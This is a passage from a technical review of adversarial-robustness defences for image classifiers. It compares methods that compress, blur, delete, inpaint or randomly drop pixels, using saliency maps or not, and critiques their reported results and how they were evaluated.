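$$\Delta_{\min}\ \ge\ \min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x)\odot(1-m)\|_q}.$$

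Here $f_y$ is the score of the correct label, $f_j$ is the score of another label, and $m$ is 1 at the flagged pixels and 0 elsewhere. Under an L-infinity budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute gradients at the remaining pixels. The bound leaves out the flagged pixels on the assumption that training has made each of their gradients small.

That step fails when there are many such pixels. In the earlier linear example, each light pixel had a weight of 0.05. Leaving out all 990 of them would give a bound of $5.495/10\approx0.55$, but the label flips at 0.092. The bound is safe only if the defence deletes the flagged pixels from the pictures it classifies.

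### Compressing the background harder

*SAD* (Tran, Patrick and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used JPEG compression to suppress the background. Its defence computes a saliency map, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and compresses each block according to its average saliency. In one example, it stores the salient blocks at 90% quality and the background at 20%.

A separate network, PiCANet, computes the map from the attacked picture, as it would in real use. PiCANet predicts the regions that people find salient. An attack on the classifier isn't designed to change PiCANet's output, so this partly avoids the problem that led Prakash and colleagues to average the maps of five labels. An attacker who knows about PiCANet could attack it too.

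Tran and colleagues made FGSM and DeepFool examples against VGG16, then measured how well saliency networks could still find the main object in the cleaned pictures. They left classification to future work, so the experiments don't show whether the defence restores correct labels.

On 1,000 complex scenes, the correlation between one saliency network's maps and maps drawn by people was 0.912 for clean images and 0.843 after an FGSM attack. The best version of the defence raised it to 0.862, while uniform JPEG compression left it at 0.840. DeepFool barely lowered the correlation, to 0.909, and the defence lowered it slightly further, to 0.904.

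These figures suggest that compressing the background harder damages the object less than compressing everything equally. They are not evidence that the compression would stop an adaptive attack, and uniform JPEG compression failed completely against one in *DRIFT*.

### Blurring the unimportant pixels

In an honours thesis at Pennsylvania State University, *Robust Image Classification Based on Pixel Importance*, Chun (2022) trained a classifier on pictures with their unimportant pixels blurred. The method keeps the 15% of pixels that score highest on a saliency map and replaces the rest with pixels from a heavily blurred copy. Chun tested four kinds of saliency map on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, birds and cars), using 1,200 training pictures and 300 test pictures.

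Chun ran the FGSM and NewtonFool attacks before and after blurring the test pictures. NewtonFool uses gradients to lower the probability of the current label. The following results are for the classifier trained on pictures blurred using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a score back through the network to the pixels.

| Test pictures | Unimportant pixels blurred | Whole picture blurred |
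|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.67% | 87.67% |
| FGSM, then blur | 88.67% | 87.00% |
| NewtonFool, then blur | 88.67% | 85.67% |
| Blur, then FGSM | 77.67% | 75.67% |
| Blur, then NewtonFool | 16.33% | 14.33% |

Blurring guided by the saliency map after the attack completely undid both attacks, but blurring the whole picture worked almost as well. The largest gap between the columns is three points, or nine pictures. As with pixel deflection, most of the benefit came from disturbing the perturbation and very little from the map. The thesis doesn't say whether the maps for attacked pictures were computed from the attacked or the clean versions.

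The last two rows do not show a proper adaptive attack. As in the blocking experiment of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the attack comes after the defence, and the image is not blurred again. The 16.33% may therefore make the defence look weaker than it is. The 88.67% makes it look stronger than it is, because neither attack took the blur into account.

Chun concludes that training on blurred pictures makes a classifier more robust, but the results without blurring at test time are mixed. Training on blurred rather than original pictures raised accuracy under the NewtonFool attack from 27% to between 31% and 52%, depending on the saliency map, but lowered accuracy under FGSM from 82% to between 65% and 73%. Clean accuracy fell from 90% to between 68% and 83%.

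### Smaller training budgets for less influential pixels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed Pixel-reweighted Adversarial Training (PART) in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*. PART varies the perturbation budget across pixels instead of removing any. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same L-infinity budget at every pixel, typically 8/255. PART keeps that budget for pixels that Grad-CAM marks as important and lowers it to 7/255 for the others.

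The training procedure has three steps:

1. Use ordinary adversarial training for the first 20 of 80 epochs (passes through the training set), because the maps of an untrained network are unreliable.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM map for each training picture, scale it, and mark pixels with a value above 1 as important.
3. Run PGD on the picture, multiply the perturbation at every other pixel by 7/8, and train on the result.

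The maps come from clean training pictures, which the trainer has. The finished classifier does not use a map, so an attacker cannot manipulate one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the classifiers with 20 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Both could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
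|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 82.58% | 43.69% | 41.63% |
| CIFAR-10, PART | 83.42% | 43.65% | 41.74% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 91.06% | 49.83% | 45.48% |
| SVHN, PART | 93.14% | 50.34% | 45.67% |
| TinyImageNet-200, ordinary | 43.51% | 11.70% | 10.53% |
| TinyImageNet-200, PART | 44.87% | 11.93% | 10.76% |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet-200 contains small photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.1 points, and robust accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the gain under AutoAttack was smaller than the variation between runs. Combining PART with TRADES and MART, two improved forms of adversarial training, gave similar results. However, computing the maps raised the training time on CIFAR-10 from 75 to 131 minutes.

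### The adaptive evaluation of PART

Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack generated examples with PART's own method, allowing changes of up to 12/255 to important pixels and 8/255 to the rest. With 100 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 36.84% for PART and 36.72% for ordinary adversarial training. With a version based on another strong attack, accuracy was 35.17% and 34.85%, respectively.

This attack applies its extra strength to the pixels where PART trained with the full budget. A better test would apply it to the less influential pixels, where PART trained with a smaller budget. The AutoAttack results partly provide this test, because AutoAttack could change those pixels by 8/255, more than PART allowed during training. They also count as an adaptive test, since PART adds no step at test time that an attack would need to account for.

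Zhang and colleagues also checked for signs that the network seemed robust only because its gradients were obscured. As the PGD budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy fell from 43.65% to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%. A working attack should lower accuracy in this way as its budget grows, but accuracy with the blurred Grad-CAM mask stayed at 10%.

### What PART implies about unimportant pixels

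Training against weaker changes to unimportant pixels did not make the classifier noticeably easier to fool, which is mild evidence against the claim that attacks work mainly through those pixels. But the limit on changes to these pixels was reduced by only an eighth. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it further, to as little as 4/255, clean accuracy rose more and robustness dropped slightly, so attacks do work partly through these pixels.

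The linear experiments of Tsipras and colleagues suggest where PART's clean accuracy comes from. Lowering the perturbation budget for some pixels should let the classifier give them weight at a lower correlation with the label, so it can use more of them. PART would then work by letting the network rely a little more on pixels that are weakly correlated with the label.

Zhang and colleagues offer nearly the opposite explanation, that PART directs the network towards the important regions. They support this with example maps in which PART's networks concentrate more on the object, such as a horse, though a few examples can't settle the matter. A useful control would give the smaller budget to randomly chosen pixels, or lower the budget slightly for every pixel, but they report neither.

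An earlier experiment in the paper shows only that location matters. It compared two networks, each trained with a perturbation budget of 6/255 in one quarter of each picture and 12/255 elsewhere. Moving the quarter with the smaller budget from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and robust accuracy from 46.75% to 47.69%.

### Reversing the rule

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) does the reverse of PART. Its method, SIP-AT, leaves the salient pixels of each training image untouched and attacks only the rest. For the CIFAR datasets, the salient pixels are the smallest group that accounts for half of the total gradient of a separate, adversarially trained network.

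They compared the methods using AutoAttack, which could again change every pixel. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | PART | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.39% / 28.40% | 79.99% / 34.89% | 82.34% / 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 83.85% / 45.52% | 78.48% / 33.84% | 86.07% / 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 53.98% / 14.76% | 52.88% / 14.48% | 58.97% / 11.79% |
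| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 57.39% / 17.23% | 51.84% / 14.78% | 63.93% / 13.00% |

PART did worse than ordinary adversarial training in three of the four comparisons, so its published advantage may depend on the training settings. The settings clearly affected the results, since ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave 28.40% accuracy under AutoAttack here, compared with 41.63% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

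SIP-AT had the highest clean accuracy in every row. PART and SIP-AT favour opposite pixels, but both train against a weaker attack than usual, which alone tends to raise clean accuracy. The gain is therefore poor evidence about which pixels an attack uses.

Robust accuracy is more informative. In three of the four rows, SIP-AT was 3 to 9 points less robust than ordinary training, which suggests that attacks also work through the salient pixels that SIP-AT never attacked in training. Using a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds, Redgrave and Czajka measured 5.04% accuracy under attack when the map came from people outlining the bird and 1.64% when it came from gradients. The gradient map may have done worse because it exempts the pixels to which its source network is most sensitive.

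Even so, SIP-AT kept most of the robustness of ordinary adversarial training on the CIFAR datasets, while networks without adversarial training scored 0%. A convolutional network shares its filters across the picture, so training against changes to the background also affects how it responds to changes on the object. These results therefore don't prove that most of the attack lies outside the salient pixels.

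More accurate maps may help a little. Replacing Grad-CAM with two related methods barely affected PART. But *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), which uses masks in another form of adversarial training, reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack with SAM, a model that outlines objects, than with Grad-CAM (56.10% vs. 54.56%).

### Where attacks spend their budget

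*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) directly measures where perturbations fall. It ranks locations by the size of the gradient on the clean picture and adds up the absolute changes in the top tenth. The existing attacks it uses for comparison put between 10.6% and 11.3% of their total change there, compared with 10% for an even spread. Because the perturbation is spread almost evenly, nearly nine tenths of it lies outside the most important tenth of the picture.

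The paper's attack shifts more of the perturbation to the important locations. It put 28% of the total perturbation in the most important tenth of locations on CIFAR-10, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on ImageNet. It performed better than the evenly spread attacks under the same limits on each pixel and on the average change.

The linear example gives the same result. When the total change is limited, a unit of change to a heavy pixel shifts the score 20 times as much as a unit of change to a light one, so the attacker should change the heavy pixels as much as possible first. A defence that keeps the pixels with the largest gradients would leave these changes in place.

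## The opposite rule: removing the pixels that drive the prediction

If an attacker gains most by changing the pixels with the largest effect on the score, a defence might do better to delete those pixels and keep the rest. A successful attack has changed the prediction, so something in the attacked picture must now support the wrong label, and an importance map for that label should show where it is. The defence needs neither the clean picture nor the true label. A wrong prediction can cause a defence that protects high-scoring pixels to keep the wrong ones, but here it helps locate the pixels that the attacker exploited.

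The most influential pixels of a clean picture usually belong to the object, so deleting them can make the picture harder to classify. A defence that uses this rule must either repair the damage or first detect attacks and delete pixels only from the attacked pictures.

### Deleting or inpainting the influential pixels

In *CIIDefence*, Gupta and Rahtu (2019) compute class activation maps for several of the highest-scoring labels, inpaint small areas where the maps are strongest, and apply wavelet denoising. Pixel deflection also combines maps for the top few labels, but it protects the areas they highlight. Both groups reported good results against fixed attacks, although they treated similar areas in opposite ways. In Gupta and Rahtu's tests, BPDA with a simple differentiable substitute did not break their defence, though a closer substitute might have.

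Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, use a separate detector to choose the pixels. They start from the observation that attacks seeking a small L2 change tend to stop just past the boundary between two labels, where the loss changes quickly. They measure this with the length of the loss gradient for the predicted label $\hat y$:

$$S(x,\hat y)=\left\|\frac{\partial L(x,\hat y)}{\partial x}\right\|_2 .$$

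One detector is trained to recognise attacked pictures from this gradient. L-infinity attacks often leave the picture further from the decision boundary, where the gradient looks normal, so a second detector takes the picture itself as input. The defence uses the result from whichever detector is more confident.

Li and colleagues then take the gradient of the detector's loss and treat the pixels where it is large as the ones the attack has altered. To test this, they attacked VGG11, a smaller version of VGG16, with DeepFool, C&W and DDN, another attack that seeks small L2 changes. Setting the top 5% of pixels to zero reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 63.7%. Setting the top 10% to zero gave a higher success rate, of 78.0% to 79.4%, which Li and colleagues attribute to losing information the classifier needs.

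The experiment has no control in which the same number of pixels is deleted at random. These attacks are fragile enough that pixel deflection, even without its map, undid most DeepFool and C&W attacks by changing very few pixels at random. A drop of 36 points is therefore weak evidence that the attack depended on the particular pixels deleted. Also, the detector's gradient measures a pixel's influence on the detector, which may differ from its influence on the classifier.

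The full defence replaces some of the suspect pixels, chosen at random, with random values and fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on the altered pictures. This copy classifies only the pictures that the detector flags. On CIFAR-10 it correctly labelled 75% of pictures after an untargeted C&W attack and 77% after PGD, compared with 86% for the original classifier on clean pictures. Fine-tuning probably accounts for some of this recovery.

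Li and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks that tried to both fool the classifier and evade the detector. None succeeded on more than half of the ImageNet pictures, but targeted DDN succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 pictures. Its average L2 change was 0.618, only 37% larger than against the bare classifier. Li and colleagues argue that this was not a real success because the attack took about 40 hours on 10,000 pictures, but a determined attacker could spend that long. Pictures that evade the detector never reach the deletion step, so these tests provide no evidence about deletion itself.

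Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, delete influential pixels only to detect an attack. They score pixels with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline picture $x'$, such as a black one, to the actual picture:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

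Here $F$ is the score of the predicted label. For a linear classifier with a baseline of zero, the result is the pixel's contribution, $w_ix_i$. The detector masks the pixels with the highest positive scores and flags the picture if the label changes. The following table gives the share of pictures whose label changed.

| Pictures | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
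| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71% to 76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| C&W | 53% | 97% |

Masking clearly affects attacked pictures more than clean ones, but the detector would wrongly flag a third of clean ImageNet pictures. The effect is largest for DeepFool and C&W, the attacks that stop closest to the decision boundary. Masking random pixels would have shown how much of the difference comes from the fragility of attacked pictures. Jha and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade the detector.

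### Testing each part of a perturbation alone

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance-powered Trustworthy Defense via Remove Then Restore*, come closer to the restoring test, which puts clean values back at chosen pixels. They compute a saliency map of the attacked picture from the gradient of the predicted probability. They call a pixel "salient" if its saliency is at least 1.5 times the map's average, and "trivial" otherwise. They then add either the salient or the trivial part of the perturbation to the clean picture. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, the salient part did nearly as much damage as the whole perturbation, while the trivial part did much less.

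The earlier linear example gives the opposite result, so this one isn't true by definition. In that example, the average weight is 0.0595, so the threshold is about 0.089 and only the ten heavy pixels are salient. With a budget of 0.12, applying only the salient part of the perturbation lowers the score from 5.495 to 4.295, which still means "dog", while applying only the trivial part lowers it to −0.445, which means "cat". The networks that Fu and colleagues tested therefore seem to depend less on large numbers of weak pixels than the linear example does.

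The threshold doesn't fix the number of pixels in each part. If the gradient sizes followed an exponential distribution, for instance, 22% of the pixels would be salient and would hold 56% of the total gradient. Fu and colleagues did not report the actual shares or compare the salient part with a random set of pixels of the same size.

They also split the pixels by attacked importance, not clean importance. But they observe that the salient pixels in CIFAR images cluster on the object, which means many of these pixels probably have high clean importance too. If so, the result counts against the claim that attacks depend mainly on pixels the classifier hardly needs.

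### Rebuilding what deletion destroys

Deleting pixels on the object also removes evidence for the true label. In one MNIST example from Fu and colleagues, removing the salient pixels from attacked versions of the digit 1 restored the correct label, but with only 48% to 62% confidence, depending on the attack. Doing the same to the clean digit lowered the confidence from 99.6% to 90.3%.

To repair this damage, they set the salient pixels to zero and train a generator to rebuild the picture from the trivial ones. The training uses FGSM and PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy was as follows:

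| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.89% | 1.37% | 0.00% |
| Deletion only | 88.89% | 26.41% | 21.12% |
| Generator only | 77.32% | 77.10% | 73.05% |
| Deletion and generator | 78.94% | 85.62% | 71.11% |
| Both, with an added consistency penalty in training | 81.56% | 86.03% | 82.48% |

Most of the recovery comes from the generator. Adding pixel deletion to the generator raised accuracy by 8.5 points under PGD and lowered it by 1.9 points under AutoAttack. The first two rows have identical clean accuracy, which is surprising if the defence deleted the salient pixels of clean images.

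The complete defence is also more accurate under PGD than on clean images. A perturbation designed to lower the true label's score carries information about that label, and a generator trained on such perturbations may have learned to use it. Under an adaptive attack with BPDA, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 52.98%. Fu and colleagues do not describe what this attack substituted for the deletion step, so its strength is hard to judge.

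*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) disturbs the influential regions instead of deleting them. It builds on diffusion purification, which adds random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, then removes the noise. The added noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack but weak enough to preserve the object in the image.

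Pei and colleagues therefore add strong noise where the classifier responds most and weak noise elsewhere. They build the mask in three steps:

1. At the end of each of the classifier's main blocks, combine the sizes of the activations across all channels into one map.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and mark the values above a threshold.
3. Take every position that at least one map marks.

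The calculation uses no label, so a wrong prediction doesn't determine which regions the mask covers. The diffusion model first fills in those regions, using the rest of the picture as context, until the noise is equally strong everywhere. It then cleans the whole picture.

The table compares this method with an earlier one that adds the same noise everywhere, on ImageNet under PGD with EOT and a budget of 8/255. The numbers in the first column set the strength of the noise.

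| Noise | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 everywhere | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 everywhere | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 everywhere | 61.71% | 41.67% |
| 0.4 in the mask, 0.2 elsewhere | 74.51% | 60.06% |

This is the best evidence that the opposite rule works against whole-picture perturbations, because the combination beats uniform noise at either of its two strengths. But the method also adds a step to the denoising procedure that makes the filled regions match their surroundings, and it averages the classifier's output over several runs. Some of the gain may come from these changes.

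Pei and colleagues do not report results for a random mask of the same area, which would show how much the location matters, or for an inverted mask, which would test the rule of disturbing the background more. They did leave out one block at a time when building the mask for CIFAR-10, and accuracy under attack stayed between 57.61% and 59.38%, a difference of about nine of the 512 test pictures.

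The attacks were adaptive, although they took their gradients from an approximation of the denoising process. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 59.38% under PGD with EOT, 80.45% under AutoAttack and 86.72% under BPDA with EOT. The lowest figure is the measure of robustness. The adversarially trained networks in the same comparison were slightly more robust, with a lowest accuracy of 61% to 63%, under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was lower, at about 88% compared with 93%.

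### Patches

The opposite rule is easier to justify against adversarial patches, because a patch on the background can determine the label, as the altered sky did in the earlier dog example. Jha and colleagues show how a patch shifts importance in a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat. The pixels showing the people on board were among the highest-scoring 2% in the clean picture, but not after the attacker added the patch.

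When Jha and colleagues masked the top 0.4% of pixels in pictures where a patch had fooled the classifier, the label changed in 98% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the patch. In a 299-by-299-pixel picture, 0.4% is about 358 pixels. Even if all of them fell inside the 50-by-50-pixel patch used in one of the attacks, they would cover only about a seventh of it, so masking a small part of a patch can be enough to disable it.

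Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, tried to recover the correct label as well. His defence looks for dense clusters in the saliency map for the predicted label, because the influential pixels of a clean photograph usually form thinner, more scattered shapes. It fills small holes in the clusters, discards small clusters and blacks out those that remain. For comparison, he inpainted patches whose locations were given in advance. The table gives the share of successful targeted attacks that each method undid on VGG-19.

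| Patch size | Known location, inpainted | Location found from the map, blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the picture | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 67.2% |
| 25% | 68.5% | 15.3% |

The defence evidently found small patches easily. The gap is wide for large patches, though part of it may come from blacking out the area instead of inpainting it. The defence also lowered clean accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. Weaker attacks were harder to undo because the patch left a fainter signal in the map. When an untargeted attack stopped as soon as the label changed, Hayes recovered only 63.0% of labels for a patch covering 2% of the image.

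He then designed an adaptive attack that still changed 2% of the pixels but spread them over a larger area. The attacker knew how the defence worked and estimated its thresholds. The defence recovered 91.2% of labels when the altered pixels were spread over 5% of the picture, 73.3% for 10%, 29.9% for 25%, and 4.6% when the attacker could use the whole picture. The defence failed because it searched for dense clusters, so the altered pixels may still have had high attacked importance. A defence that ranked pixels one by one might have found more of them, but Hayes did not test one.

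*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the saliency map with a method called CRAFT, which breaks a network's activations into "concepts", patterns that recur across pictures of a class, and ranks them by their influence on the prediction. The defence takes the two most influential concepts for the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active. A patch that makes the classifier predict "golf ball" should activate the concepts for golf balls, so the defence again uses the wrong label to help locate the patch.

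Mehrotra and colleagues tested the defence on ten ImageNet classes, with patches covering 1% to 3% of the picture. It recovered the correct label in 94.4% to 96.0% of successful attacks and kept 97.9% of predictions on clean pictures. PatchCleanser, a certified defence based on exhaustive masking, recovered 90.3% to 92.2% and kept 96.9%, but they had cut its number of masks from six to three.

Raising the share of pixels blurred from 1% to 10% increased recovery from 52–62% to 96–98%, but clean accuracy fell to 95.6%. They acknowledge that an attacker might design a patch to manipulate the concepts, but leave such attacks to future work.

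### How far the two rules agree

The opposite rule is better for patches, because a defence has only the attacked picture, and if it keeps the pixels that score high there, it will keep the patch. When the patch is on the background, deleting those pixels instead removes mainly the patch. Deleting the pixels that score low on the clean picture would also remove such a patch, along with the rest of the background, but may keep a patch that covers part of the object.

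For other attacks, the answer depends on the budget and the kind of map, as the linear example shows. In the table, the L-infinity attack lowers all 1,000 pixels by 0.12, while the L0 attack changes six heavy pixels from 0.5 to −0.5. A positive score means "dog", the correct label.

| Pixels deleted after the attack | L-infinity attack | L0 attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.645 | −0.505 |
| The 990 light pixels, which have low clean importance | 3.8 | −1 |
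| The ten heavy pixels, which have the largest gradients | −5.445 | 0.495 |
| Every pixel that supports "cat" | 3.8 | 2.495 |

Deleting the pixels that support the predicted label works against both the L-infinity and L0 attacks, whereas deleting by clean importance works only against the L-infinity attack and deleting by gradient size works only against the L0 attack. Under the L-infinity attack, the supporting pixels are the light ones, so this rule selects the same pixels as the rule based on clean importance. Integrated gradients can identify these pixels because, unlike the size of a gradient or an activation, it distinguishes support for a label from evidence against it.

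Even this version would leave nothing of the clean picture if it deleted every supporting pixel, because all the pixels support "dog". The defence must therefore limit how many pixels it deletes or detect the attack first. With a strict limit, the defence would fail against the L-infinity attack, where it has to delete 300 light pixels before the label returns to "dog". In a network with many labels, a pixel may also support both the true label and the wrong one.

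The conflict remains when a perturbation covers a whole photograph and the object scores highly on both maps. Fu and colleagues describe a similar case on CIFAR, and some of Xu and colleagues' C&W examples also fit. In these cases, deleting the background leaves the most harmful part of the perturbation, while deleting the object removes that part along with the evidence for the true label. This may be why deletion alone raised accuracy under PGD to only 26% on CIFAR-10.

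### An experiment to separate the rules

None of these papers compares the two rules with equal numbers of deleted pixels. An experiment to do so could have five steps:

1. Take pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Attack each one with a background patch, an L0 attack and an L-infinity attack, and continue until the wrong label leads by a clear margin, so that a little noise won't undo the attack.
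2. Compute a map of the clean picture for the true label and a map of the attacked picture for the predicted label, using the same method for both.
3. Select $k$ pixels in three ways: those with the lowest clean importance, those with the highest attacked importance, and a random set. Repeat this for many values of $k$.
4. Put the clean values back at the selected pixels and record how often the correct label returns.
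5. Repeat the test with inpainting in place of the clean values, and inpaint the same pixels in the clean picture.

Step 4 would show which pixels the attack depends on, and step 5 would add the damage that deletion causes. Some of the random sets should have clumps similar to those in the other two, since a mask's shape alone can affect the label.

Removing pixels by attacked importance should restore most labels for the patch attack once $k$ is about the size of the patch. Using clean importance should require removing more pixels, because the patch ranks as low as the rest of the background. If the background filled 60% of the picture and its pixels were ranked randomly, the lowest-ranked 20% of the picture's pixels would include only about a third of the patch.

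If the L-infinity attack works mainly through pixels the classifier hardly needs, restoring the pixels of low clean importance should recover more labels than restoring a random set. If it works mainly through the object, restoring the pixels of high attacked importance should do better. All three sets might recover about the same number of labels, which would mean the attack doesn't depend much on either group.

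## Removing pixels at random or by exhaustive masking

An importance map can be wrong, and an attacker who knows how a defence computes it can try to manipulate it. Some defences avoid both problems by not measuring importance. They remove pixels at random, or try a mask in every position, and rely on the image being redundant enough to classify from the remaining pixels. The attacker then can't choose pixels that are sure to be kept.

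### Training on a tenth of the picture

*Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) starts from the argument of Tsipras and colleagues that robust classifiers rely on a few features that correlate strongly with the label. No fixed set of pixels can serve as those features in photographs, so Hosseini and colleagues look for pixels that are useful as a set. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a classifier that already has one of them gains little from the others and more from pixels further away, which overlap less in content.

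This suggests keeping only a small share of the pixels, spread across the whole picture. If they are chosen at random each time, the classifier sees many different versions of each training picture, and the attacker doesn't know which pixels will be kept.

The defence sets each colour value to zero with a fixed probability, the drop rate, in both training and testing. Each pixel's red, green and blue values are dropped independently, so at a drop rate of 90% about 27% of pixels keep at least one value.

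The experiments used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. At a drop rate of 90%, clean accuracy on GTSRB was about 4 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 93.9% to 81.1%, or to 83.0% when the drop rate varied between 0 and 100% during training.

Hosseini and colleagues attacked the classifiers with PGD under three budgets:

| Budget | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
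|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3% of pixels | 3% of pixels |
| L2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| L-infinity | 32/255 | 16/255 |

Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 presumably corresponds to 8/255 on the usual scale. Under all three budgets, higher drop rates raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

The strongest result was under the L0 budget, from a version that averaged the scores from ten random subsets and rejected pictures whose scores were spread over many labels. At high drop rates, it was about as accurate on attacked pictures as on clean ones. Rejection can raise accuracy only if rejected attacks count as successes for the defence or are left out of the total, so the result isn't directly comparable with ordinary robust accuracy.

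The attack was adaptive, since each step averaged the gradient over ten random subsets. But at a drop rate of 90%, a given colour value is missing from all ten subsets with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$, so each step had no gradient for about a third of the values. An attack that used more subsets might well have done more damage.

They also computed gradient maps for the classifier trained with varying drop rates. Most of the large gradients fell on dropped pixels, which contributed nothing to the prediction. A defence that ranked pixels by gradient would have put many of these dropped pixels near the top.

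### Dropping pixels and filling the gaps

Classifiers trained on ordinary pictures lose accuracy when pixels are missing. In *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, Zuo and Zeng (2021) took CIFAR-10 pictures that a network classified correctly and erased 5% of the pixels at random, which cut accuracy from 100% to 35.9%. When they erased 5% to 15% of the pixels and inpainted the gaps, accuracy was between 90.5% and 96.6%. Several defences therefore rebuild the picture after dropping pixels.

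In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) drop each pixel value with probability 0.5 and look for the simplest picture that fits the rest. With $m$ equal to 1 at the kept values and 0 elsewhere, the rebuilt picture $z$ minimises

$$\|m\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The first term keeps $z$ close to the received picture $x$ at the kept values. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it smooths away fine detail. The kept values still contain their part of the perturbation, so the defence relies on smoothing to weaken it.

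Guo and colleagues tested this defence on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary pictures. Against fixed FGSM, IFGSM, DeepFool and C&W attacks, the defence classified 30% to 40% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 76% for the undefended network on clean pictures. Averaging the predictions for 30 random crops did better, at 40% to 60%.

Zuo and Zeng's Erase-and-Restore only detects attacks. Several times, it erases a random 10% of the pixels, inpaints them and classifies the result. A small second classifier then compares the scores from before and after the erasing and inpainting. On ImageNet, the better of two versions detected about 99% of C&W images and 95.0% of DeepFool images, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean images.

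The C&W attacks in this test used confidence settings of at most 1, so they stopped soon after the label changed. The detector may therefore rely on the same fragility that pixel deflection did. Zuo and Zeng also report strong resilience to adaptive attacks. Their inpainting method has no gradient at some points, which they consider an obstacle for attackers, but BPDA can often get round such obstacles.

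*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) drops pixels from a picture at random and treats the result as a table of numbers with missing entries. It then fills the table with values that fit the remaining pixels and need as few strong patterns from singular value decomposition as possible. Most CIFAR-10 pictures need fewer than five of these patterns to capture 90% of their energy (the sum of their squared values). Yang and colleagues train the classifier on pictures rebuilt this way, using ten random masks for each.

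The main ME-Net experiments kept between 80% and 100% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the researchers attacked a separately trained copy of the bare network and passed the resulting images to ME-Net. Its accuracy under seven-step PGD was 91.8%, compared with 7.6% for the bare network and 64.2% for a network with adversarial training. They also tested ME-Net against BPDA, and reported that a version with adversarial training beat the best earlier defences.

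Adaptive attacks later overcame both reconstruction defences. Guo and colleagues had argued that randomness and the lack of a usable gradient would protect their defence, but Yang and colleagues list it among the methods that failed under the attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients*. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented ME-Net and twelve other defences in 2020. Rebuilding a picture removes only perturbations that don't look like picture content. An attacker can aim for one that does, such as a faint change along whole rows, which takes few patterns to describe and should survive both the dropping and the rebuilding.

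### A guarantee from random ablation

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) give a guarantee against any attack that changes at most a certain number of pixels. Their defence runs the classifier on many random subsets of the picture, each with $k$ of its $d$ pixels, and returns the label it predicts most often.

Suppose the attacker has changed $r$ pixels. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible subsets, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them contain no changed pixel. The chance that a random subset contains at least one is therefore

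$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}} .$$

A subset without changed pixels is identical to the same subset of the clean picture, so it gets the same vote. The attack can thus change at most a share $\Delta$ of the votes. If the correct label has a share $p$ on the clean picture, it keeps at least $p-\Delta$ after the attack, and it must win if

$$p-\Delta>\tfrac12 .$$

On MNIST, with 45 of the 784 pixels kept and 8 attacked, the chance of seeing no attacked pixel is

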